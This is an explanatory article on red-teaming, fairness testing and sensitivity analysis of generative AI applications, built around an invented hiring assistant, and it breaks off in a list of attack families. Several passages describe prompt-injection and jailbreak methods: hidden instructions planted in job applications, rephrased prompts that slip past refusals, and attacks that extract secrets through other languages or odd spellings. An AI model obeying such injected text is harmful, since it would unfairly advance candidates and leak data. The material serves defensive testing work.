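# Adversarial testing, fairness assessment and sensitivity analysis of generative AI applications

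## What is being tested, and why ordinary software tests are not enough

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a request. Organisations build it into products that answer customers, draft documents and sort applications, and they use three kinds of test to find out how these products can go wrong. Adversarial testing, often called red teaming, deliberately searches for inputs that produce unacceptable output. Fairness assessment compares how the product treats different groups of people. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when something that should not matter is altered, such as the order of paragraphs in a document, and traces the change to its causes. All three extend methods that software engineers already use. Using generative AI to write tests for conventional software is a separate subject. Dasanayake, Mohanani and colleagues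 (2026) surveyed 64 practitioners about it in *Generative AI in Software Testing*.

### The parts of an application

These tests examine an application, meaning the whole product that a user interacts with. Its central part is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), which has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from a Singapore government agency, describes the other usual parts. An input filter screens what the user sends. The system prompt gives the model the developer's standing instructions. A retrieval component fetches relevant documents from a database or website and adds them to the request. An output filter checks the model's response before the user receives it. Many applications also have tools, which let the model act on other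 systems, for instance by sending an email or changing a record.

The example throughout is an invented product that helps a company hire an accounts manager. The company receives several hundred applications, and an assistant summarises each one in a paragraph and recommends "interview" or "reject". The input filter removes photographs and dates of birth. The system prompt instructs the model to judge candidates only against the job requirements. Retrieval supplies the job description and the company's hiring guidelines, the model writes the summary and the recommendation, and the output filter blocks any summary that mentions health or religion. A tool then enters the result in the recruitment database, where a recruiter reads it.

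If this assistant rejects a good candidate, the model may have misread a foreign degree, the input filter may have deleted the line that named the degree, or retrieval may have fetched last year's job description.

### How engineers test conventional software

Conventional testing starts from a specification, a statement of what the program should do. The tester picks an input, works out the expected output from the specification, runs the program and compares the actual output with the expected one. Suppose the recruitment database has a function that calculates length of employment. Given a start date of 1 March 2019 and an end date of 1 March 2022, it should return three years, and any other answer is a fault.

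Tests of this kind vary in scope. A unit test checks one small piece of code, such as the date function. An integration test checks that pieces work together, for instance that the calculated figure reaches the right field of the database. A system or end-to-end test runs the whole product. Engineers rerun the tests after each change, as regression tests, to see whether old faults have returned or new ones have appeared.

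Testers cannot try every possible input. SWEBOK, a guide to the software engineering profession's body of knowledge, describes testing as choosing a finite set of cases and then deciding whether each outcome is acceptable. Testers commonly divide the inputs into classes that the program should handle alike, try one or two from each, and add values at the boundaries. Coverage measures then indicate how thorough the set is. Statement coverage is the share of lines of code that the tests execute, branch coverage is the share of either-or choices in the code that the tests run both ways, and the mutation score is the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests catch.

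Much of this still applies to the hiring assistant, because its date function and database code are ordinary programs. IMDA also presents its own tests as a complement to unit, integration and system testing. The difficulties start with the parts of the application that involve text generated by the model.

### What changes when a model writes the output

*The same input can give different outputs.* At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and normally draws one at random. Developers can set a parameter called temperature to zero so that the model always takes the most probable token, but the output is still not fully repeatable. According to *GYROval* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*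 (2026) traces the effect to rounding. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text can then differ too. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical completions once it used calculation routines that do not depend on the batch. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot control these routines.

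A test of a generative AI application may pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday even though nobody has changed the application. Engineers call such tests flaky and normally try to fix them, but here the variation comes from the application itself.

*Many outputs are acceptable.* Two good summaries of the same application can have almost no phrases in common. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness as often "distributional rather than point-valued". A test has to accept legitimate variation and still catch real failures, which it cannot do by comparing each output with one stored answer.

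*The input can be any text.* The same twenty sentences can be arranged in more than two quintillion orders. An input space this large would be manageable if testers could still divide it into classes and test a few inputs from each. That works for the date function because the code applies the same rule to every date in a class. There is no guarantee that a language model will treat two applications alike, even if a recruiter would. Code coverage does not help either, since nearly every request runs through the same lines of code. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted measure of test adequacy for applications in which a model uses tools, and that practitioners judge adequacy project by project.

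*The supplier can change the model.* A conventional third-party software component has a version number and stays the same until an engineer installs a new one. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine model suppliers. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Requesting a dated version reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because suppliers can also change the filters, instructions and routing around a model. Abraham and Bucknall found no supplier that lets outsiders verify that the system it serves is the one in its safety report.

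Some changes are accidents. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that, in August 2025, sent about 0.8% of requests for the company's model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that accepts much longer inputs. A routine adjustment later raised the share, to 16% in the worst hour. Customers had changed nothing, and the company's own evaluations did not detect the decline in quality that users were reporting.

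Changes like these are hard to tell from chance. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave several Claude models 25 programming prompts, three to five times each. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suspect that the supplier changed something without announcing it, but with so few runs, ordinary variation between runs would explain the result just as well.

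Rerunning a stored set of inputs at least makes changes between versions visible. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the share of inputs on which two successive versions reach different outcomes. If a new version of the hiring assistant changes its recommendation on 12 of 300 stored applications, the drift is 4%. Some of the 12 changes may be improvements, so the company still has to reread those applications to judge them. The measure also misses cases where the recommendation stays the same but the summary has become wrong.

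### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

A test oracle is a means of deciding whether an output is correct. For the date function, the oracle is a calendar. The summary of a job application has no exact oracle, and the difficulty of finding a usable substitute is called the oracle problem. This problem is older than generative AI. Programs that simulate weather or search large databases also produce answers that nobody can check by hand.

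The review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) lists several forms of partial oracle, including expected values, properties that every output must have, and labels from a classifier. The company could ask recruiters to decide on 50 applications and treat their decisions as expected values, though recruiters disagree with one another. It could require that a summary name only employers that appear in the application. It could also have a judge, either a person or another language model, score each summary against written criteria.

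Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs with each other, so the tester does not need to know the correct output for each input. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu introduced it in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) uses squaring as an example. Someone who does not know the square of a number still knows that the number and its negative must have the same square. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. It has the form R_i ⇒ R_o, meaning that whenever the relation R_i holds between inputs, the relation R_o should hold between their outputs. The tester takes a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input that satisfies R_i, runs the program on both, and reports a violation if the outputs do not satisfy R_o.

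For the hiring assistant, one such relation concerns the order of sections in an application. R_i is that two applications contain the same statements but order the education, experience and skills sections differently. R_o is that the recommendations are the same. Suppose the company uses a program to reorder the sections of 200 applications, and the recommendation changes for 24 of them. The company can identify these inconsistencies without deciding who deserved an interview. Some of the changes would have happened anyway, because the output varies between runs. To estimate how many, the company also submits the 200 original applications twice and finds that the recommendations differ for 8. Reordering therefore accounts for roughly 16 of the 24 changes.

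Other relations require a direction instead of equality. Deleting the accounting qualification that the job demands should never turn a "reject" into an "interview".

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports the largest trial of the method on language models. The researchers collected 191 relations from earlier research, programmed 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all of which are now old. On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The researchers read a sample of more than 900 violations and found that about 62% were real faults. Many of the false alarms came from transformations that altered the meaning, such as an automatic misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others came from the program that compared the two outputs.

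Missed faults are the more serious limit. Cho and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could check what the relations overlooked. In about 27% of all tests, the relation held although the model's answer to the source input was wrong. Only 10% of tests had both a wrong source answer and a violation, so the relations flagged little more than a quarter of the wrong answers. Wrong answers can still satisfy a relation, as in the hiring case, where an assistant that rejected everybody would pass the reordering test. About 11% of tests showed a violation although the source answer was right, which usually points to a fault on the follow-up input that the labelled data could not have revealed.

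The researchers also reran the failing tests until each had ten results. About 62% failed at least six times out of ten, so the researchers conclude that flakiness is not a major concern. That seems right for an average over thousands of tests, but it is less reassuring for a single pair of applications, because nearly 40% of the failing tests failed in five or fewer of the ten runs.

Tan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Ethics Testing*, apply the idea to harmful content. They start from an innocent request, insert an objectionable phrase by a fixed transformation, and require the application to respond with a warning. In one trial they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to rename a function in some code with a phrase about a knife attack, and it complied without comment. When they put a similar phrase into the program's printed text, ChatGPT gave a warning but still supplied the code. An image generator warned when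 the prompt described a father hitting a boy, but produced a violent picture when the prompt had him hit a ball first.

These five small case studies, some on tools that have since been replaced, show only that such inconsistencies occur. Their relations are also looser than the one about squares. A rule that a certain phrase must always trigger a warning only sets an expectation for one output, and it is debatable because a crime novelist or a police database might need the phrase. The comparison between prompts is more persuasive because the two responses should have matched, whichever was right. ChatGPT blocked a request that began "Imagine you are a teacher" but accepted the same request when it began "You would like to teach".

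### A common form for the three methods

Tan and colleagues contrast their proposal with fairness testing, which uses pairs of inputs that differ in a group attribute, and with adversarial prompting, which looks for the worst case. To show what these approaches have in common, let x be an input, such as one job application. Let T be a set of changes to x, t any one of those changes, and f the AI application being tested, so that f(t(x)) is the output for the changed input. Let s be a function that scores an output, with higher scores for worse results.

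- Adversarial testing looks for the largest value of s(f(t(x))) over all the changes t in T.
- Fairness assessment looks for a difference. A parity test compares the average of s(f(x)) for applicants from group A with the average for group B. A counterfactual test compares s(f(a(x))) with s(f(b(x))), where the changes a and b give one application two different cues to group membership, such as two names.
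- Sensitivity analysis looks for the spread of s(f(t(x))) as t runs through T, and for the changes that contribute most to it.

Suppose x comes from a candidate whom the company's recruiters would certainly interview, and let s be the share of ten runs in which the assistant recommends "reject". The testers prepare six versions, with three layouts and two names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds:

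| Layout | Name A | Name B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Skills section first | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| One unbroken paragraph | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The adversarial result is 0.7, from the unbroken paragraph under name B. The counterfactual result is about 0.23, the difference between the column averages of 0.40 and 0.17. The sensitivity result is a range from 0.1 to 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

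The same set of runs gives three findings, and none of them can replace the others. The worst case does not show how often it would occur. The average gap between the names does not show that most of it comes from one layout. An assistant that rejected this candidate every time would have no gap and no spread, and only the worst case, at 1.0, would reveal the problem. Ten runs is also a small sample, because the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 is a single rejection.

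The methods also differ in which changes T contains. In fairness assessment and sensitivity analysis, T normally contains only changes that should not affect the outcome, so each test is a metamorphic relation whose output rule is equality. In adversarial testing, T may contain any change that a real user could make. For the hiring assistant, that includes adding a line in white text instructing the model to recommend an interview, and s would then be the share of runs in which an unqualified candidate is recommended.

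### Testing the whole application or one part

So far f has stood for the complete application. IMDA calls testing at this level output testing. The tester treats the product as a closed box and judges only its outputs, which are what users will experience. Scores for the model alone are a poor substitute because the application's filters, instructions and documents alter the outputs.

Component testing examines the individual parts of a system. The glossary of ISTQB, the software testers' certification board, defines a component as a part of a system that can be tested on its own. To check whether the input filter works, the company could send 500 applications through it alone and count how many lose a line they should have kept. It could also run the whole system with and without the filter and compare the results, a procedure known as ablation, to see how the filter affects the recommendations.

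Checking an application's intermediate steps is worthwhile even when its outputs seem good. IMDA points out that an application can retrieve irrelevant documents and still happen to give the right answer, which it may not do the next time. Where the model uses tools, Huo and colleagues recommend testing the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and results. The hiring assistant might return a sound "reject" recommendation but overwrite another candidate's record in the process, and someone reading only the recommendation would not notice.

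Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes both a failure and a success of such tests. In March and April 2026 the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, got worse for many users, while the service that supplies the model on its own was unaffected. One cause was a fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It had passed code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Another was a new instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short, which had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. Engineers then removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance from the instruction, and the company withdrew it on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

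## Turning a risk into test cases and scores

A company that is about to release a hiring assistant usually starts with a worry such as "it might be unfair", which is too vague to test. The company first has to decide what counts as unfair, which job applications to try, who or what will score the outputs, and how many failures it will accept. Adversarial testing, fairness assessment and sensitivity analysis all depend on the score s that results from these decisions, so a mistake in any decision affects their results.

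### From a worry to a definition

Social scientists have long measured things like ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI poses the same difficulty. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, which has four levels:

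- The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a word such as "unfair".
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to something that testers can observe.
- The instrument is the procedure that produces the numbers, including the scoring instructions and whoever or whatever applies them.
- The measurement is the number that comes out.

In the hiring example, recruiters worry that the assistant will reject good candidates, the company's lawyers worry about sex and race discrimination, and past applicants complain that someone held a career break against them. These concerns all belong to the background concept. The company starts with the applicants' complaint and defines a summary as unfair if it counts something against the applicant that has no bearing on the job requirements. To apply the definition to the text, it lists three indicators: a negative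 remark about a personal characteristic such as age or health, a career break presented as a weakness, and a foreign qualification discounted although the job advertisement accepts it. A summary fails if it contains any of these, and the measurement is the share of summaries that fail.

Wallach and colleagues consider a similar case, text that demeans social groups. Their indicators are linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and they count the occurrences. The hiring company uses a yes-or-no rule instead, because one such remark can lose someone an interview. A summary with three bad remarks counts three times under Wallach and colleagues' rule but only once under the company's, so the two rules can rank the same pair of AI applications differently.

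Things can go wrong at every level:

| Level | In the hiring test | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that recruiters, lawyers and applicants mean by "unfair" | The company asks only its lawyers and never hears about career breaks |
| Systematised concept | Counting something against an applicant that has no bearing on the job | The definition covers only criticism, so it misses a summary that calls a disabled applicant "inspirational" and ignores her accounting experience |
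| Instrument | The test applications, the scoring instructions and the judge | The judge fails every summary that mentions a career break, even neutrally |
| Measurement | The share of summaries that fail in one run | The new model has already seen the test applications in training, so its score improves although the assistant has not |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a precise definition can still be useless. In their hypothetical example, a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Testers would agree on the score, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

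Chouldechova and colleagues give a real example of a faulty instrument, a set of 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues published in 2024. Each prompt was meant to draw out a response that breaks the usage policies of large AI suppliers, yet one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. Many of those successes may have been answers to questions that the policy allows.

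Wallach and colleagues attribute such errors to researchers' tendency to go straight from a vague concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes, started from broad definitions, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype, and they may have decided differently from one another. A separate written definition also lets more people take part, because a former applicant can object to a sentence about career breaks, but few could find the same fault in a scoring program.

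Once the company has a definition and an instrument, it can check whether the scores behave as they should. Wallach and colleagues describe several checks, three of which suit the hiring test. The scores should resemble those from another instrument that uses the same definition. They should differ from a plain measure of negative tone, since a summary can be harsh about a missing qualification and still be fair. The company should also examine the consequences of using the scores. If it responds to a poor score by blocking every mention of a career break, the summaries will omit the explanations of applicants who explained theirs well.

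### How official guidance organises the work

The main American guidance comes from NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use, covers all kinds of AI. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote its companion for generative AI, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which NIST released on 26 July 2024. An unsigned online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the framework's four functions as govern, map, measure and manage. For the hiring company, governing covers who is responsible for the work, mapping means working out where the assistant could do harm, measuring means testing it, and managing means acting on the results. The summary also lists the profile's twelve risks, which include confabulation (false statements presented as fact), harmful bias, data privacy, information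 security and environmental impact.

A company that uses NIST's generative AI profile should record which version it followed, because the profile's status is a little unsettled. NIST issued it under an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2026 NIST still offered the profile on its website, but noted that the underlying framework "is being revised". In April 2026 it also published a concept note for a further profile on critical infrastructure.

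Singapore's Starter Kit, published in January 2026, is narrower and closer to a testing manual. IMDA aligns it with the NIST framework, particularly the "measure" function, and concentrates on five risks:

- false or invented statements, often called hallucinations
- bias in decision making, meaning recommendations that are systematically unfair to some groups
- content that is harmful, illegal or against the organisation's policies
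- leaks of sensitive information
- attacks by prompts that try to override the application's safeguards

The company first identifies which risks matter and sets thresholds, then runs the tests, then analyses the results. For the first step, IMDA suggests listing the ways people will use the application and considering the five risks for each. A failure in the hiring assistant is more severe because it affects people's life opportunities. A harmful failure is also more likely because the assistant produces hundreds of summaries, and a tired recruiter may stop checking them. Bias in decision making matters here, and the company's definition of an unfair summary falls under this risk.

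IMDA recommends ready-made public tests for some risks, but none for bias in decision making, because the meaning of fairness and the characteristics that should inform a decision vary with the use. The hiring company therefore has to write its own test cases.

### Writing the cases

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more for higher risks. It calls these figures good practice and says there is no "magic number". They reflect the experience of practitioners, including more than 30 companies in a testing pilot, rather than a statistical calculation. Fifty cases will usually reveal a common fault but can easily miss a rare one.

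The company treats each of its three indicators as a narrow topic and prepares 50 applications for each, 150 in all. Each application needs a rule for deciding whether the output is acceptable. For an applicant who spent two years caring for a parent, the rule might allow the summary to mention the break but not to present it as a lack of commitment.

Test cases should vary in how directly they prompt the failure. In its safety guidance for developers, Google distinguishes explicit adversarial queries, which directly request something a policy forbids, from implicit ones, which are likely to cause a violation without asking for it. An explicit case for the hiring assistant would include a manager's note asking for someone without family commitments. In an implicit case, the cover letter might mention in passing that the applicant returned to work when her children started school. Google advises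 including both, because subtle cases are harder for models and safeguards to detect. It also advises varying the length, tone and complexity of the inputs, and keeping some data out of training, which guards against the contaminated score in the table above.

Real applications from earlier hiring rounds are a good source of test cases, and a language model can write variations on them. IMDA recommends involving subject experts and starting with a small batch, since a few outputs are often enough to reveal a badly worded case.

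The choice of cases also affects what the failure rate means. The company has deliberately collected applications with career breaks and foreign degrees, but most applications in the next hiring round may contain neither. A failure rate of 5% on this set would therefore not imply that 5% of summaries will fail in that round. To estimate the rate for that round, the company would need a random sample of the applications it receives.

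### Rules, people and language models as judges

The next step is to score the 150 summaries. The simplest judge is a rule written in code, such as a search for the phrase "lack of commitment". It gives the same result every time and suits criteria that a program can check exactly. But this search will miss "her time away raises questions", and it will flag a summary that says the applicant's references show no lack of commitment. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a judge that looked for fixed strings scored an attack at 0% on every model, while another judge scored it as high as 43% on some GPT models.

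People can read for meaning, but the company has to choose who will judge the outputs. Recruiters know the job, applicants who have taken career breaks may notice slights that recruiters overlook, and crowdworkers cost less but need more training. Wallach and colleagues recommend written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, followed by a pilot to find out where the judges disagree. IMDA advises keeping the scale simple, often just "acceptable" or "unacceptable", because people apply finer scales inconsistently.

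A language model given the same written criteria can score thousands of summaries cheaply and can handle paraphrase. IMDA warns that such a judge may change its answer between runs, prefer longer outputs, or share the weaknesses of the model it is judging. A model trained for one kind of judgement tends to be more consistent, but it costs more to build and may not work for anything else. IMDA concludes that model judges should supplement expert judgement, not replace it. It considers that they may not yet perform well enough on subjective topics, where people also disagree.

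Chouldechova and colleagues give a good reason to distrust any single figure for how often model judges agree with people. Studies of attacks seldom define success clearly, so it is uncertain what a judge's reported accuracy refers to. They also show how much the choice of judge can matter. In one set of attack results, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made Haiku look safer. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. If both judges scored the same responses, they disagreed on at least 40% of those from Haiku. These models are now old, and the comparison does not establish which judge was closer to human opinion, but it does show that judges need checking and cannot be assumed to be neutral.

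The company therefore has to measure agreement for its own judge and its own definition. Recruiters label a sample of summaries without seeing the judge's scores, and the company compares the two sets of labels. The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure when failures are rare. If 25 summaries in 1,000 are unfair, a judge that passes every summary matches the recruiters' labels 97.5% of the time but misses all 25 unfair ones.

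Two separate rates are more informative. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable summaries that it marks as failures. Both rates treat the recruiters' labels as the truth, so they are only as reliable as the recruiters and the guidelines.

### Setting the pass threshold in advance

IMDA recommends setting the threshold before testing, because people who have seen a result are tempted to adjust the threshold to fit. Changing it afterwards is legitimate if documented evidence supports the change. The company might tighten it because the failures turn out to be worse than expected, or relax it because a later safeguard reliably catches them.

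For severe or irreversible harm, IMDA proposes "hard gates", where a single failure in the test set blocks release. For other risks, it suggests comparing the application with, for instance, human performance, the previous version or similar products. The hiring company could have its judges score summaries that recruiters wrote last year. If the judges found 3% of those unfair, the company might require that no more than 3% of the assistant's summaries be unfair, and add a hard gate for negative remarks about health.

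Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines the two approaches. It offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% safe responses, so an application could fail 80 prompts and still reach the threshold. But a single failure in a high-stakes category, such as harmful specialised advice, calls for investigation whatever the overall score. The default is based on the judgement that most users are benign and that no application can resist every attack. A 95% threshold is reasonable for casual misuse, but an agency facing more determined attackers would have reason to raise it.

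Thresholds also depend on which mistakes matter more. IMDA notes that an employer may want to avoid missing deserving candidates or to avoid interviewing underqualified ones. An assistant can make one of these mistakes rarely and the other often, so a single threshold for "accuracy" would hide which one the employer most wants to avoid. The hiring company should also record whether its 3% limit applies to the judge's reported rate or to an estimate of the true rate, since the two can differ widely.

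### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the company runs its test and the model judge marks 18 of the 150 summaries as unfair. That is 12%, four times the limit. In the earlier comparison with the recruiters' labels, the judge had a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1.

The summaries that the judge marks as failures come from two sources. Let p be the true failure rate. A share p of all summaries are real failures, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of them, which contributes TPR × p. The remaining share, 1 − p, are acceptable, and the judge wrongly marks a fraction FPR of them, which contributes FPR × (1 − p). Adding the two gives the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use for attack success rates when each prompt gets one response:

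observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the hiring assistant, p = (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.025, so the estimated true rate is 2.5%. Counting per 1,000 summaries makes the result easier to see:

| | Judge marks as unfair | Judge marks as acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really unfair | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Really acceptable | 97.5 | 877.5 | 975 |
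| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Fewer than one in five of the flagged summaries is actually unfair. The judge's labels match the recruiters' on 90% of all summaries, but they inflate the failure rate almost fivefold. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for matches by chance, is only about 0.28 here, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The corrected figure is just below the 3% limit, but the company shouldn't announce a pass, because the results are too uncertain to show whether the assistant meets the limit. The estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate (FPR). With an FPR of 0.12 the estimated true rate would be zero, and with an FPR of 0.06 it would be about 7%. If the company had estimated the FPR from 200 acceptable summaries and the judge had wrongly flagged 20 of them, the real value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.15. The 18 flags in 150 are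 also subject to chance.

Having recruiters read all 18 flagged summaries would help more than refining the arithmetic. They would probably find three or four that are unfair, and would also see why the judge wrongly flagged the others. They should read some unflagged summaries too, because the judge misses about one in ten unfair summaries.

Judge errors do even more damage to comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two systems that are equally safe, each with a true attack success rate of 0.5. The same judge scores both and is right 80% of the time on each. Yet on average it reports 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. The formula gives the reason:

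| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more real failures than it falsely reports on system A, but falsely reports more than it misses on system B. A larger test would not remove the resulting gap in scores and would only make it look more certain.

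The numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one rule-based and one using GPT-4, often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may also be more likely to produce confused responses, which some judges count as successful attacks. The researchers recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each method of attack.

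The same precaution applies to comparisons between groups of applicants. Suppose 2.5% of summaries are actually unfair among people with a career break and among people without one, and the judge's TPR is 0.9 for both groups. If its FPR is 0.15 for the first group, because it tends to misread neutral mentions of the break, and 0.05 for the second, it will report failure rates of about 17% and 7%. This gap of about ten percentage points comes entirely from the judge's errors. To detect this, the company needs enough human labels from each group to estimate the judge's error rates separately.

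## How adversarial testing searches for failures

The company's 150 test cases cover three faults it already knew to look for. Adversarial testing searches for faults nobody has listed, and the tester uses each answer from the application to help choose the next input. IMDA recommends a fixed test set for foreseeable problems, plus red teaming for blind spots, rare failures and long conversations. The search can be carried out by people, a program or both.

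### Planning an exercise with human testers

The organisers have to agree on a scope first, because "red teaming" means different things to different specialists. In cybersecurity, it usually means testing the whole technical system, including whether an attacker can damage it or shut it down. IMDA uses the term for testing the content an application produces, using both harmless and hostile inputs. OWASP, a nonprofit security organisation, covers both security and safety in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026). The manual divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface (every point where an outsider can influence the application), exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

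An exercise can target specific risks or be open-ended. The hiring company tests whether an applicant can get an undeserved interview and whether anyone can extract another applicant's personal data. It leaves the last day open-ended.

The company then writes a threat model, a short statement of who might cause a failure, what they want and what they control:

| Person | Aim | What the person controls |
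|---|---|---|
| Unqualified applicant | An interview | The documents in one application |
| Data thief | Other applicants' details | The documents in one application |
| Prejudiced recruiter | A shortlist without parents | Notes and follow-up questions to the assistant |
| Honest applicant | A fair reading | An unusual layout, career or use of English |

The threat model includes the honest applicant because failures can happen without an attacker. It also affects what testers should know. Applicants cannot read the system prompt, so a tester who has read it will probably find faults faster than a real attacker would. Sharing the prompt with testers saves time, but the company should record that it did so.

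IMDA describes three kinds of tester: AI and security specialists, who know common attack techniques; subject experts, who understand the harm; and intended users, who can tell how an output would affect them. The hiring company might recruit a security engineer, an employment lawyer, two recruiters and several people who have returned to work after a career break. It also needs testers who speak the languages people apply in. IMDA suggests mixing junior testers, who often try creative things, with senior ones, who think more about the whole system.

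Large developers also involve people outside their own staff in testing. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft programme that works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts. Testers may have to read distressing material, so IMDA advises limiting their exposure and arranging support.

### From first inputs to a graded finding

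Testers usually start from a small set of inputs and vary them. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* suggests writing dozens of examples per category by hand, as close as possible to what the product will receive. It warns that safety features will probably catch highly toxic language, so a set full of insults would mostly test those features.

Ordinary inputs can be just as effective at exposing failures. In late 2024, experts from nine Asian countries tested four language models for cultural bias in Singapore's first red teaming challenge. Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that 86.1% of the incidents they found took only one prompt. The testers therefore seldom needed an elaborate attack, but the figure does not show how often ordinary prompts produce bias, because it covers only the incidents they found.

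Other failures appear only over several turns of conversation. Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant for the ten best candidates, then for those with the most "flexibility", then for those without recent gaps. Each request might pass a test on its own, but together they could remove most parents from the list. Testers therefore have to continue the conversation and judge all of it. IMDA suggests recording how many turns pass before the application gives an unsafe response.

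Hostile instructions can also arrive inside a document, an attack that security specialists call indirect prompt injection. The model receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's documents as one sequence of text, and may follow a sentence in a cover letter as if the developer had written it. Testers therefore plant harmless marker instructions in every source the application reads, such as attachments, linked web pages and images. An application may be safe against direct requests and still fail these tests, since someone other than the user may have written the hostile text.

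Outputs vary between runs, so testers repeat an input that produced a bad response to see whether the failure recurs. They also record enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result. Advai, a British testing company, gave every test an identifier containing the type of input, the objective, and the numbers of the experiment, run, input and repeat. The hiring company would also store the model version, the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the full output.

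Suppose a tester submits an application from someone without the required accounting qualification, and the assistant recommends "reject" in all ten runs. When the tester adds a hidden instruction, the assistant recommends "interview" in seven of ten. Ordinary variation between runs is very unlikely to have caused the change.

The company then grades the finding by the harm it could do, the number of people it could affect, the effort an attacker needs and the chance that someone would notice. This one is severe because any applicant could try it, recruiters cannot see the text, and a better candidate may lose an interview. Getting the assistant to write a rude poem about accountants would be a minor finding, because only the recruiter who asked for it would read it. Someone other than the finder should confirm the grade, since testers may overrate their own discoveries.

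Google's guide calls for a report with failure rates, charts and examples of the failures. Managers can use the rates to judge how large a problem might be, but engineers mostly need the examples, with enough detail to reproduce the failures.

### Singapore's 2026 challenge

IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes an exercise in Singapore in January 2026, in which more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from simulated applications. The testers included AI researchers, cybersecurity specialists, linguists and sociologists. After a training session, they had three hours to attempt seven challenges in English and the same seven in a language of their own country. Each application contained a hidden phrase, different for every tester, and testers scored by submitting it. The rules prohibited sharing answers, overloading the applications and brute-force guessing.

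Hiding a phrase for testers to find makes a test much easier to judge, because the phrase a tester submits is either right or wrong. This format suits tests for data leakage but would not work for testing whether a summary is unfair, because somebody has to interpret the text.

IMDA groups the attacks into four families:

- Linguistic asymmetry exploits an application's failure to recognise in one language an intention that it recognises in another.
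- Token sensitivity exploits unusual spellings or encodings, which the model breaks into unfamiliar tokens and which safeguards may not recognise.
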